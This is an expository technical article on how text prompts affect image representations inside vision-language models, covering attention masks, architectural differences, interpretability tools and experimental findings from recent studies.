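# How Text Prompts Change Visual Processing in Vision-Language Models

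## How text can reach the image inside a vision-language model

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and writes text as output. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and scanned documents, and carry out instructions that refer to a scene. The usual design joins two networks. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, and a language model uses those vectors and the user's text to predict the reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

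When a vision-language model answers different questions about the same picture, it may build one internal version of the image and fetch different parts of it for each question, or the question may change the internal version itself. Interpretability researchers, who study the vectors and connections inside trained networks, have mostly assumed the first. In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) describe this view as treating image vectors as "static repositories of visual information" and argue against it. Part of the dispute can be settled without experiments, because a model's wiring determines which parts of the input can influence which others.

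### From pixels to image tokens

One example is Gemma 3, an open model family that Google released in 2025. The software resizes a picture to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches, each 14 by 14 pixels. A vision encoder with about 400 million parameters turns each patch into a vector of 1,152 numbers. Inside the encoder, every patch can draw on every other patch, so each vector carries some information about the whole picture. A connector then averages each 4-by-4 block of neighbouring vectors into one and maps the result to the width of the language model, 5,376 numbers in the 27-billion-parameter version. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) lists these dimensions from the model's code. The result is 256 image tokens, vectors that each represent a region of about 56 by 56 pixels.

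Other models differ more in their numbers than in their overall design. PaliGemma, an earlier Google model, produces 256, 1,024 or 4,096 image tokens depending on the resolution, and its connector is a single linear layer. In *PaliGemma*, Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) replaced that layer with a small neural network and got nearly the same average score, 77.1 against 77.2 for the linear layer. According to *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026), the Qwen3.5 models merge neighbouring patch vectors before projecting them.

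Language influences these encoders during training. Gemma 3, for example, uses a version of SigLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions. Some research encoders also take text as input when processing an image, but SigLIP does not, so two questions about the same photograph start from the same encoder output.

The question goes directly to the language model, which turns the words into vectors of the same width as the image tokens and puts both in one sequence. According to *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (Pei, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the model then treats image tokens as if they were text tokens.

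### Attention and the causal mask

The language model is a stack of layers, 62 of them in the largest Gemma 3. Each layer has an attention step, in which tokens take information from one another, and a feed-forward step, which reworks each token's vector by itself. In this design text and image can meet only in the attention step:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M) V

For every token, the layer computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the token's vector by three learned matrices. Q, K and V hold the results, one row per token. The entry in row p and column q of QKᵀ is a score for how well the query of token p matches the key of token q. d is the number of entries in a query or key vector, and dividing by its square root keeps long vectors from producing extreme scores. M is the mask, a table of the same shape as the scores. The softmax turns each row into positive weights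 that add up to one, and multiplying by V gives each token a weighted average of the value vectors. A layer runs many such units, called attention heads, side by side, each with its own matrices.

The effect of prompt order depends on the causal mask, M. *What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) defines M[p, q] as 0 if q ≤ p and minus infinity otherwise. The softmax exponentiates its inputs, and the exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a token gives no weight to the tokens after it. Language models need this rule because they learn by predicting the next word, and without the mask they could use that word to make the prediction. VLMs inherited the rule from the language models they are built on.

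The smallest case has two image tokens, one question token, and one token at the position where the model writes its answer. With the image first, the mask looks like this.

| | image 1 | image 2 | question | answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image 1 draws on | 0 | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ |
| image 2 draws on | 0 | 0 | −∞ | −∞ |
| question draws on | 0 | 0 | 0 | −∞ |
| answer draws on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To keep the arithmetic easy, every value in this example is a single number and all unmasked scores are equal, so each token averages the values it can attend to. The image tokens have the values 2 and 4, and the answer position has 0. The question token has the value 6 for "what colour?" and 0 for "what shape?". One attention step then gives these results.

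| Token | Image-first, colour | Image-first, shape | Question-first, colour | Question-first, shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| image 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| image 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| question | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| answer | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |

In image-first order, the image tokens come out as 2 and 3 whatever the user asks, while in question-first order they depend on the question. After one step, the answer token has the same value in both orders because it draws on all four values either way. After a second step, the answer token for the colour question is 3 in image-first order and 4.25 in question-first order, because the tokens it draws on now differ between the two orders.

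The image-first result does not depend on the simplifying assumption of equal scores. An image token's new vector depends only on its own old vector and those of the tokens before it. When those are all image tokens, the old vectors are the same for both questions, so the new vectors are too, and the same holds at every later layer. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, checked this in Qwen3-VL, an open model from Alibaba, using a photograph of a living room and two questions, one about the sport on the television and one about the cat. They compared the image tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity was 1.000 at every layer in image-first order, but fell with depth in question-first order, to 0.825 at the last layer. One photograph is weak evidence for the size of the question-first change, but it is enough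 for the image-first result because the mask guarantees it.

Because of this guarantee, software can compute the image's keys and values once, store them, and reuse them for any later question, as Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) explain in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*. *HIVE-Bench* (2026), a comparison of visual representations for robot control, puts the image before the instruction, so it can treat a language model's image tokens as independent of the instruction. The instruction reaches the robot's controller by a separate route.

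"Image-first" here means only that the image comes before the question. Chat software usually puts a system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, before both, and this can affect the image tokens. Abhinandan and colleagues measured a mean cosine similarity of 0.91 between image tokens that follow a system prompt and the same tokens with the image alone. This shift is the same for every question, so it doesn't distort comparisons between questions. But if a user asks a question in an earlier turn and then sends an image, the prompt is effectively question-first.

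Information flows freely in the other direction, from image to text. In the toy example, the image-first question token ends up at 4, an average that includes both image values, and passes that mixture to later tokens. A question token that has absorbed image content in one layer produces different keys and values in the next, so Liu and colleagues' statement that image tokens do not modify the keys or values of the text can hold only within a single attention step. Kaduri and colleagues showed how much visual content the text tokens can carry. They asked InternVL2-76B, a large open VLM, to describe 80 photographs and blocked the reply's direct access to the image tokens. Visual content could then reach the reply only through the words "describe the image". The model still named many of the right objects, and its descriptions scored 0.4 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing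 and invented objects. When they instead stopped the prompt's words from receiving information from the image, the score was zero.

### Selection, recoding and override

When a model is given an image with a red square on the left and a blue circle on the right, a prompt can affect what the model does with it in three ways. These are easy to confuse, but they differ in what happens to the image tokens.

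Selection means that the question changes which image tokens the model reads, but not the tokens themselves. For example, if the picture comes before the question, a question about the colour of the square makes the later tokens take their content mainly from the square's region, while a question about the circle makes them take it mainly from the circle's.

Recoding means that the question changes the image tokens themselves. If "How many shapes are red?" comes before the picture, the tokens for the red square may carry extra information, such as a mark that the square is the referent, the object the question is about. If the question were "How many shapes are blue?", the tokens for the blue circle would carry the mark instead. Song and colleagues report such marks in two models.

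Override means that text changes the answer even though the image tokens still carry the correct content. Suppose an image shows a red square and the prompt says "The square is blue. What colour is the square?" If the model answers "blue" while the tokens for the square still encode red, the text changed the answer at a later stage.

The wrong answer alone does not establish that. In question-first order, the false sentence might have changed the square's tokens so that they no longer indicate red, and the model would give the same answer. Image-first order rules this out in a causal model, because a sentence that comes after the image cannot alter the image tokens. If they carry red without the sentence, they also carry it with the sentence. The later tokens may still have failed to pick up the color, or they may have picked it up and the model followed the text anyway, so selection and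 override can be hard to separate in this case.

If the word BLUE is written in white letters across the red square, it may well mislead the model, but this is neither recoding nor override. The letters are pixels. They pass through the patches and the encoder like the edges of the square, and the resulting image tokens carry the word before the language model has processed any prompt. Training often strengthens this on purpose. Beyer and colleagues, for example, trained PaliGemma on tasks that included transcribing all the text in an image. Unlike a typed prompt, text in an image is harder for the model to read at low resolution. In their tests, after fine-tuning on TextVQA, a set of questions about words in photographs, PaliGemma scored 55.5 at a width of 224 pixels, 73.2 at 448 and 76.5 at 896.

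Putting the image before the question keeps the question from affecting the image tokens, but it does not protect against misleading words in the picture. Researchers call the deliberate use of such words a typographic attack.

### Where text can act in different designs

LLaVA, a widely copied open model, and Alibaba's Qwen-VL family follow the design described so far, with an encoder, a connector and a causal language model. Abhinandan and colleagues read Qwen3-VL's code and confirmed that the causal mask applies to its image tokens. Qwen3-VL also feeds encoder features into the language model at several depths, but those features contain no information about the question. In all these models, text can change how the image is represented only if it comes before the image in the input.

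Gemma 3 changes the attention mask so that the tokens of an image attend to one another in both directions, since a picture has no reading order. Text stays causal. In the toy example, both image tokens would come out as 3, and a question after the image would still not change them. Descriptions of Gemma 3 as having "bidirectional attention" are easy to misread as meaning that image tokens can also attend to a prompt that follows them, which they cannot.

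In PaliGemma, the prompt can change the image tokens even though the image comes first. Every image and prompt token can draw on every other, and only the answer is causal. In the toy example, the image tokens would become 4 and 4 for the colour question and 2 and 2 for the shape question. Beyer and colleagues chose this design so that image tokens could "lookahead" at the task. They tested it by retraining the model with a causal mask on the prompt, and then on the image as well, and both versions did clearly worse. However, the test does not isolate the effect of recoding the image tokens, because a causal mask on the prompt also stops prompt words from drawing on later prompt words. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes T5Gemma 2, which likewise puts its image tokens into a bidirectional encoder, where any text in the same input can reach them.

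Pei and colleagues changed the attention mask of a causally trained model, without retraining it, so that image tokens could attend to the text that follows them. The score on TextVQA rose from 32.0 to 38.5, but on OCR-VQA, another test of reading, it rose only from 22.5 to 23.0. They suggest that image tokens can now take in textual cues embedded in the picture. However, those words were already part of the image, and what the change newly exposes is the typed prompt. A more natural explanation for the gain is that the question changes how the image tokens represent the picture.

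DeepMind's Flamingo (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) keeps the image out of the language model's token sequence. It condenses each image or video into 64 vectors and inserts new cross-attention layers between the layers of a frozen language model. In these new layers, the queries come from the text and the keys and values come from the image, so only the text tokens are updated. The question can affect which visual information the text tokens take from the 64 vectors, but it cannot change the vectors, whether it comes before or after the image. Order still matters because each text token draws directly only on the most recent image before it, so a question placed before its image has no direct access to that image.

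InstructBLIP introduces the question earlier than any of these. Its connector is a small transformer, the Q-Former, with a fixed set of learned query vectors that collect information from a frozen encoder. *InstructBLIP* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2023) also feeds the instruction into the Q-Former, where it interacts with the query vectors through self-attention and influences what they collect. The visual vectors therefore already depend on the instruction when they enter the language model's first layer. Withholding the instruction from the Q-Former lowered accuracy from 70.4 to 63.4 per cent on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and from 48.4 to 45.9 per cent on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes. This process can be called selection, because the Q-Former selects from an encoder output that never changes, or recoding, because the language model receives different visual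 tokens. Those tokens correspond to learned queries rather than image patches, so none can be identified as the "token of the red square".

| Design | Example | Can a question after the image change the image tokens? | Can a question before it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and causal decoder | LLaVA, Qwen-VL | No | Yes |
| Two-way attention within the image | Gemma 3 | No | Yes |
| Full attention over image and prompt | PaliGemma | Yes | The format always puts the image first |
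| Cross-attention | Flamingo | No | No |
| Instruction-aware connector | InstructBLIP | Yes, in the connector | Yes, in the connector |

A newer design drops the vision encoder. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 cuts the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels and sends each through a single matrix multiplication into the language model (Gemma Team, Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). The language model then has to recognise objects itself. In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) tested how often a simple classifier could identify which of 31 concepts an image shows from the average of its image tokens. Its accuracy on Gemma 4 12B rose from 8.4 per cent at the input to 95.5 per cent at layer 21. On Qwen3-VL, which has an encoder, accuracy starts at 94.2 per cent. In an encoder-free model, a question placed before the image could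 in principle reach the image while the model is still working out what the objects are. Ogata and Nakashima suspect, though, that text and image may not be able to exchange useful information until those higher-level representations exist.

Letting text influence image processing may not improve answers. Abhinandan and colleagues found that four of the five models they tried were less accurate with question-first prompts.

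### Tools for looking inside

A model's architecture determines how text can affect its processing of an image. To study the actual effect in a trained model, researchers either read its internal vectors or change them, and only changing them gives direct evidence of cause.

Attention weights are the numbers that the softmax produces, and they show how much of each other token's value vector a token takes in. They are the obvious place to look for selection, but they can mislead because they don't show what the vector contains or whether later layers use it. In InternVL2-76B, Kaduri and colleagues found that the prompt's words made up less than 5 per cent of the tokens but received over 60 per cent of the attention. Their blocking experiment showed that those words were carrying image content, so the weights alone could make the image seem less important than it was.

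A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal vectors, like the one Ogata and Nakashima used to name concepts. To look for recoding, Song and colleagues trained probes to tell from an object's image tokens whether the preceding question was about that object. In the middle and late layers, accuracy rose well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. It stayed at chance with control prompts that contained no question, including one that described every object. These controls help rule out the possibility that the probes were detecting only the presence of text. However, the probe results show only correlation, because the model may not use the information that a probe finds in its vectors.

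The logit lens needs no training. It takes a vector from a middle layer and runs it through the model's own final step, which turns vectors into words. In the living-room photograph, Abhinandan and colleagues got "soccer" and "Barcelona" from patches of the television and "asleep" and "striped" from patches of the cat. This evidence is also correlational, but the method is useful for spotting override because it can reveal a correct word at the image tokens when the model's answer is wrong.

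Attribution scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. Many methods use gradients, which measure how sharply the output would change if part of the input changed slightly. The scores are therefore estimates of influence and still need to be checked by intervention. Abhinandan and colleagues tried one such method on the living-room image and found that the scores fell mostly on background and border patches.

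Attention knockout adds minus infinity to chosen entries of the attention mask, so that certain tokens cannot attend to certain others, and then compares the model's answers with and without the block. This is a causal test, but a narrow one. Blocking the answer's direct link to the question does not remove the question's influence, because the tokens in between have already taken in some of its information and pass it on. A small drop after a knockout therefore shows that the direct link added a little to what the indirect routes carried, but the question as a whole may have contributed much more.

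Activation patching copies internal vectors from one run of a model into another. A researcher could put "How many shapes are red?" before the picture in the first run and "How many shapes are blue?" before it in the second, then copy the vectors for the square's image tokens from the first run into the second. If the answer changes, the difference between the runs lies at least partly in those vectors. If the model is causal and the image comes before the question, patching would change nothing, because those vectors are the same in both runs.

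Ogata and Nakashima used a coarser variant of patching. They added noise to all the image tokens of Gemma 4 12B after one layer at a time and asked the model whether the object in the picture was alive. Noise added after any layer up to about layer 23 of 48 lowered the model's score to what it would get by always giving the more common answer. Noise added after later layers did not lower the score. For this model and this question, any recoding that appeared only in the later layers would have come too late to affect the answer, even if a probe could detect it easily.

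A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal vectors to encourage some behaviour. To compute one, Song and colleagues took an object's image tokens when the text referred to that object, subtracted the same tokens when it didn't, and averaged the differences over many images. Adding this vector to a blue cross can make a model that is counting green shapes count one too many, so the direction is enough to change the answer. Any large added vector can disturb a model, so a comparison with a random vector of the same length is essential. In their tests, the random vector was consistently less effective. They also subtracted the direction from objects the text did refer to, to make the model count too few. This is better evidence that the model normally relies on the direction.

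## Where a model looks when the question changes

When the image comes before the question, the question cannot change the image tokens, so it can only affect how later tokens use them. Researchers can measure this effect by asking two questions about the same photograph and comparing which image tokens the later tokens use. Most studies start with the attention weights because the model already computes them.

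### Whose attention, and averaged how

Each attention head gives every text token a set of weights over the image tokens. These weights form an attention map when laid out on the image grid. A language model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer produces 1,024 such maps for one text token, so "where the model looks" is undefined until someone picks a token and a way to combine the maps.

Researchers differ in which token's attention they measure. *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025) uses the attention of the token at which the answer starts, averaged over heads but kept separate for each layer. (MLLM stands for multimodal large language model, another name for a VLM.) *Direct Visual Grounding by Directing Attention of Visual Tokens* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2025) uses the attention of the last token of the finished answer.

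Chen, Tan and Shen (2026), in *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs*, argue for taking attention maps from the words of the prompt rather than those of the reply. Each word of a reply depends on the words before it, and these can shift its map. In their example, the target is a duck's neck, but the map highlights the wing. They take the target word's map from the last layer, average it over heads, and subtract the average map of the two neighbouring marker tokens, which carry no meaning of their own. In Qwen2-VL-7B, 9.7 per cent of the resulting map's weight fell inside the named part of an object, a modest improvement on the 8.5 per cent for the best method based on the reply. The approach works only when the image comes before the question, because otherwise the causal mask stops the question's words from attending to the image.

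Where a model looks also depends on the layer. In InternVL2-76B, Kaduri and colleagues found that the reply's tokens attend heavily to the image in the first few layers, then much less, then somewhat more between layers 20 and 40. Attention maps from the early and late layers concentrate on a few patches with no evident meaning, while those from the middle layers spread over several regions of the scene.

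Esmaeilkhani and Latecki report that in the final layers, answer tokens give little or no attention to the image tokens most relevant to the question. Ordinary fine-tuning raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy at counting the crossings of two lines from 27.9 to 49.1 per cent. To correct the attention, they added a penalty during training that pulled the last answer token's attention towards the crossings, and accuracy reached about 55 per cent. This suggests that where attention falls matters for the answer, although the penalty also gave the model information about where the crossings were, which ordinary fine-tuning does not.

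Averaging attention over heads can hide the pattern a researcher is looking for. If one head out of 32 puts all its weight on a ball and the others put theirs on a corner of the sky, the ball gets about 3 per cent of the average. *Gaze Heads* (2026) reports redirecting what a model describes by changing the attention of only 100 heads, so a small minority of heads can have a large effect on the output.

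### Dividing by a general description

Some patches attract attention whatever the user asks. To remove them, Zhang and colleagues compute two maps of the same image, one for the question and one for the instruction "Write a general description of the image." They then divide the first by the second, patch by patch:

relative attention = attention under the question / attention under the general instruction

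Suppose an image has four patches, which show sky, a dog, a ball and grass. The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity the weights on the patches add up to one.

| Patch | General description | "What colour is the ball?" | Relative attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Dog | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Ball | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Grass | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.80 |

In the ordinary map for the colour question, the sky is by far the brightest patch, but in the relative map the ball is brightest because its weight has doubled. Relative attention comes close to the definition of selection because it measures a change that the question makes. But a patch whose weight goes from 0.001 to 0.004 gets a ratio of 4 even though the model hardly attends to it in either case. And a prominent object may get a ratio near 1 even when the question is about it, because a general description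 would mention it anyway.

To score a map, Zhang and colleagues add up the relative attention inside the box that contains the answer and divide by the average for all boxes of the same size. In the example, with boxes of one patch, the ball scores 2.00 / 1.13, or about 1.8. A score of 1 means that the answer's box gets only average relative attention. They computed the score for BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5 on the validation set of TextVQA, whose questions are about words in photographs. It was well above 1 in most layers of all four models, and about as high when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly.

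So these models could attend to the right place and still misread it. The main reason seems to be that the text was small. LLaVA-1.5 answered 50.7 per cent of the questions correctly when the relevant text filled at least a twentieth of the image, but only 39.4 per cent when it filled less than a two-hundredth. For those small targets, adding an enlarged crop of the right region raised accuracy to 70.0 per cent. The crop both enlarges the text and points to it, but the attention scores suggest that the models could already locate it.

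This is consistent with the finding that relevant tokens get little attention in the final layers, because a region can receive a tiny share of total attention and still receive twice as much as other regions of its size.

### Bright patches that do very little

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, studied the image patches that receive high attention for every question. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same irrelevant patches received high attention whether the text token was "knife" or "cup". They call these patches visual attention sinks, after a similar pattern in language models, which give large attention weights to tokens with little meaning, such as the marker at the start of the text.

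Sinks have a recognisable signature. Most entries of an image token's vector are of moderate size, but in a sink a few particular entries are enormous. In LLaVA-1.5-7B these are entries 1,415 and 2,533, and the start marker has the same two. Kang and colleagues therefore define a sink score:

φ(x) = max over the sink entries d of |x[d]| / RMS(x)

Here x is the token's vector, and RMS(x) is its root mean square, which measures the typical size of its entries. A token counts as a sink if its score is 20 or more. The definition uses neither the question nor the attention weights, so it is an independent way to tell which bright patches to distrust. Most sinks lie in the background.

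They then blocked the text tokens from attending to the sinks, and performance barely changed. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens clearly reduced performance. The difference arises because attention multiplies each token's weight by its value vector, so a token with a large weight can still contribute little. If the sky patch above has a weight of 0.56 and a value vector of length 0.1, it contributes a vector of length 0.056. A ball patch with a weight of 0.20 and a value vector of length 2 contributes a vector of length 0.4, about seven times as long. Kang and colleagues measured these products in the model and found that sinks contribute much less than other image tokens.

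Even if a sink is useless, it uses up attention weight that other patches could have had. Moving 60 per cent of the sinks' weight to the other image tokens raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MM-Vet, a test of mixed visual skills, from 31.1 to 33.7, but raised its score on the larger VQAv2 test only from 78.5 to 78.6. These gains came from changing only the heads that already attended mostly to non-sink parts of the image. Moving the weight in every head left the model unable to answer at all.

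### Attention compared with other kinds of attribution

Attention weights show how much one token draws on another, and gradients estimate the effect of a slight change to the image. Perturbation-based attribution actually changes the image. Its simplest version, occlusion, covers one region at a time, runs the model again and records how far the probability of the answer falls. This method has the clearest causal meaning of the three, but it is slow, and the probability may fall partly because the blank square looks unnatural, not only because the region is hidden.

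Comparing these methods is hard because nobody knows in advance which part of an image a model used. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, got around this with chest X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around medical findings. Every question asked whether there was evidence of a certain finding. They kept a question only if the model passed three checks:

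- it answered correctly;
- it changed its answer when an image editor removed the finding from the box;
- it kept its answer when the editor altered the area outside the box.

For the remaining questions, the box contained what the model relied on. The test covers six open models from the Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma families, with 1,880 questions that the models answered immediately and 2,060 that they answered after writing out their reasoning.

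Xiong and colleagues compared their own method, MedFocus, with 11 existing ones. The score is the area shared by the highlighted region and the expert's box, divided by the total area the two cover. A map has no edges, so they needed a threshold to turn it into a region. They first used one fixed threshold for all methods, then tuned the threshold for several methods on separate questions. These are the average scores for immediate answers, in per cent.

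| Method | What it measures | Fixed threshold | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Weight given to each image token | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| Integrated gradients | Sensitivity of the answer, summed along a path from a blank image to the real one | 13.2 | 26.4 |
| Occlusion | Fall in the answer's probability when a region is covered | 20.4 | 25.8 |
| MedFocus | The same, for whole anatomical regions | 37.9 | Not needed |

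With the fixed threshold, occlusion looks clearly better than attention and gradients. After tuning, the three score within about one point of each other, so the apparent ranking came mostly from where the maps were cut off. All three perform poorly. Gradient-weighted attention had the best score of the existing methods on ImaGenome, one of the three X-ray collections, at 39.2 per cent, but it achieved this by marking far too much. It covered 99.9 per cent of the expert's box, and only 39 per cent of what it marked was inside the box.

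MedFocus covers named regions, such as the left lung or the outline of the heart, and reports the one that matters most. It takes its list of regions from the ImaGenome collection, which may give it an advantage there. It beat the best existing method by 15 points on ImaGenome but by little more than one on VinDR-CXR. The benchmark is also narrow. Only 2.3 per cent of the candidate questions passed the checks for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and because all the questions have the same form, the results are little evidence of how well a method tracks a change of question.

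*GLIMPSE* (2025) includes a test that needs no expert boxes. It deletes patches in order of their score and tracks the model's confidence in its answer. If the map ranks the patches that matter first, confidence drops early and the area under the curve is small. Raw attention scored between 0.72 and 0.90 in three comparisons, while maps of human attention scored between 0.59 and 0.85 and were lower, and therefore better, each time. In this test, human attention was a better guide to which patches the model depended on than the model's own attention weights.

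### From the image to the question to the answer

Interventions can trace how visual information moves through a model. In early multimodal models, text and image tokens could attend to each other. Frank, Bugliarello and Elliott (2021), in *Vision-and-Language or Vision-for-Language?*, removed one kind of input from such models and measured how much worse they became at predicting missing parts of the other. Removing the image hurt word prediction much more than removing the text hurt object-category prediction. In a causal model with the image first, information can flow only from image to text, because the attention mask stops image tokens from attending to the text after them.

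In *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024) used attention knockout to trace the remaining direction in four LLaVA-family models. They used six types of question from GQA, the dataset about everyday scenes, averaging 920 image-question pairs each. Some were about a single object ("What was used to make the door, wood or metal?"), others about a relation ("Is the door to the right or to the left of the bed?") or a comparison. They analysed only pairs that the model answered correctly.

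The experiments blocked different attention links at different depths and recorded how the probability of the correct answer changed. One stopped the question's tokens from attending to any part of the image. Another blocked only the regions containing the objects the question was about. Others stopped the last position, where the model produces its answer, from attending to the image or to the question.

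The results suggest three steps. In the lower layers, the question's tokens take in general information about the whole image. In the middle layers, they take in information about the objects relevant to the question. In the higher layers, the combined information passes from the question's tokens to the last position in the input. The first transfer could be much the same for any question. The second is selection in the sense used here, and it happens at the question's tokens, before the model starts to answer.

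Kaduri and colleagues, also in 2024, located the transfer in InternVL2-76B by blocking access to the image from different layers onwards. Blocking it from layer 40 hardly changed the model's descriptions, but blocking it from layer 20 severely damaged them. Leaving the image accessible only in the middle layers, about a quarter of the total, had little effect on the descriptions. They also found that the words for a particular object attend strongly to its region while the model writes them, so details come straight from the image tokens. However, their prompt always asked for a general description rather than anything specific, so the experiment doesn't show how far the visual content in the prompt's tokens depends on the question.

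### What newer models do, and what they could do

These 2024 studies inferred the route from what happened when they blocked it. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, instead used activation patching to find the route that a model takes when nothing is blocked. (Two of them, Frank and Elliott, also worked on the 2021 study.)

They gave the model the same question with two different images, for example a circle and a square. While the model processed the circle, they replaced the vectors of the question's tokens with those from the square run. The image tokens still came from the circle, but the question's tokens now contained any information they had picked up from the square. The model would answer "square" if it relied on the question's tokens and "circle" if it used the image tokens directly. The table shows the share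 of Qwen3-VL-4B's answers that followed the question's tokens when their vectors were replaced at every layer.

| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 0% | 3% |
| Say where one object is relative to another | 98% | 91% |
| Say where an object is in the image | 0% | 90% |

The route therefore depends on the task. When the model names an object, information moves directly from the image tokens to the last position. When it identifies relations between objects, the information passes through the question's tokens first. When it reports the position of a single object, the route depends on the image, perhaps because the model must first find the object if the photograph is cluttered. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL show the same pattern, and InternVL3.5-4B broadly does too.

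The form of the prompt can also change the route. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, the route for naming an object shifted towards the question's tokens, although accuracy stayed about the same. Rewording the question without changing the task did not cause this shift. A plausible interpretation is that the tokens of each listed option gather evidence for or against that option.

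For single layers they report a restoration score, which measures how far a patch moves the model towards the other image's answer:

restoration = (P_patched − P_original) / (P_other − P_original)

Each P is the probability of the other image's answer, measured after the patch, in the original run, or in the other image's own run. If "square" has a probability of 0.02 with the circle and 0.92 with the square, and a patch raises it to 0.47, the score is 0.45 / 0.90, or 0.5. For relations, the score for the image tokens is high in early layers, then falls to zero as the score for the question's tokens rises. For naming, the image tokens keep a high score through most of the network, and patching the question's tokens never has any effect.

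Patching showed that Qwen3-VL-4B normally relies on the last position attending to the image when it names objects, but blocking that link in a knockout experiment did not reduce its accuracy. The information can also reach the last position through the question's tokens, which hold a spare copy of the answer that the model does not normally use. Salazar and colleagues demonstrated this second route by giving the model an image of pure noise and inserting the question's vectors from a run with the real photograph. The model still identified 82 per cent of the objects and 95 per cent of the relations correctly. So if a knockout does no harm, the model can do without the blocked link but may well use it under normal conditions.

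The results also suggest that some of the 2024 findings were specific to LLaVA. When Salazar and colleagues stopped the text from attending to the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy at naming drawn shapes fell from 100 to 24.5 per cent, the same as with no image. Accuracy did not fall for Qwen3-VL-4B or InternVL3.5-4B. Researchers who tested only LLaVA models would naturally conclude that visual information has to pass through the question.

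The findings above concern the first word of an answer. Many current models write out their reasoning first, and they can keep selecting visual information for longer. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-VL-32B count objects, either immediately or after reasoning step by step. Blocking the question's access to the image harmed immediate answers, but blocking the answer's access did not. When the model reasoned step by step, blocking the answer's access reduced accuracy. The loss was largest when the block began with the first word, about two thirds as large when it began after 32 tokens, and small when it began after 64.

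The model seems to go back to the image for information that is not yet in the text. When Osaka and colleagues supplied a description that listed the colour of every object, blocking the image no longer mattered. Blocking it still mattered when the description left out the colours, or when a correct answer to an earlier question about the same scene left out the colours that the new question needed.

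### Earlier questions about the same scene

People often put several questions about one image into a single prompt, for instance to fill in a form. If the image comes first, each question can attend to the image and to the questions before it. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined whether this helps in *Read Together, Answer Apart*. They tested 22 open models (from seven families, with 1 to 35 billion parameters) on 1,597 questions about 100 detailed scenes, with up to 16 questions per scene. Every model answered each question once alone and once as part of the full list for that scene.

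Asking all the questions together changed total accuracy by between −12.0 and +6.3 percentage points, so Guo and colleagues split the change into two rates. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that become right when the questions are asked together, and the damage rate is the share of right answers that become wrong. Repair was fairly steady across models, between 15.4 and 29.8 per cent, while damage ranged from 30.8 per cent in one of the weakest models to 4.7 per cent in the strongest.

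| Model | Right when asked alone | Repair rate | Damage rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 62.5% | 16.8% | 29.2% | −12.0 points |
| InternVL3.5-30B-A3B | 53.4% | 29.8% | 14.3% | +6.3 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 76.8% | 20.3% | 4.7% | +1.1 points |

InternVL3-8B initially had 62.5 per cent of its answers right and 37.5 per cent wrong. Correcting 16.8 per cent of the wrong answers raises its accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, but making 29.2 per cent of the right answers wrong lowers it by 18.3 points.

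Some repairs must be luck, because any change to a prompt will flip some answers. To control for this, Guo and colleagues replaced the earlier questions with arithmetic and word puzzles of the same length. The repair rate after the first question was 22.3 per cent with questions about the scene, 15.7 per cent with puzzles and 13.7 per cent with questions about another image. So most of the repair rate is not specific to the scene, but about six or seven percentage points are. The scene-specific part grows along the list. With questions about the scene, repair rose from 20.3 per cent for questions 2 to 5 to 23.9 per cent for questions 11 to 16, while with puzzles it fell from 17.3 to 14.5 per cent. Repair also rose for objects in parts of the picture that no earlier question had covered.

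Earlier questions also change which parts of the image a model attends to when it processes later ones. For the 14 models whose attention they could read and block, Guo and colleagues took the attention of each question's last token, averaged over layers, and divided the share on the target by the share on random boxes of the same size. This is the earlier attention score without the division by a general description. When the questions were asked alone, this ratio was already 1.8 to 4.0. Asking them together multiplied it by 1.01 to 1.55, depending on the model. The examples pictured in the paper show much larger changes. In a temple scene, the share of Gemma-4-12B's image attention that fell on the target rose from 2.5 to 18.4 per cent, but that model's ratio rose by a factor of only 1.28 on average.

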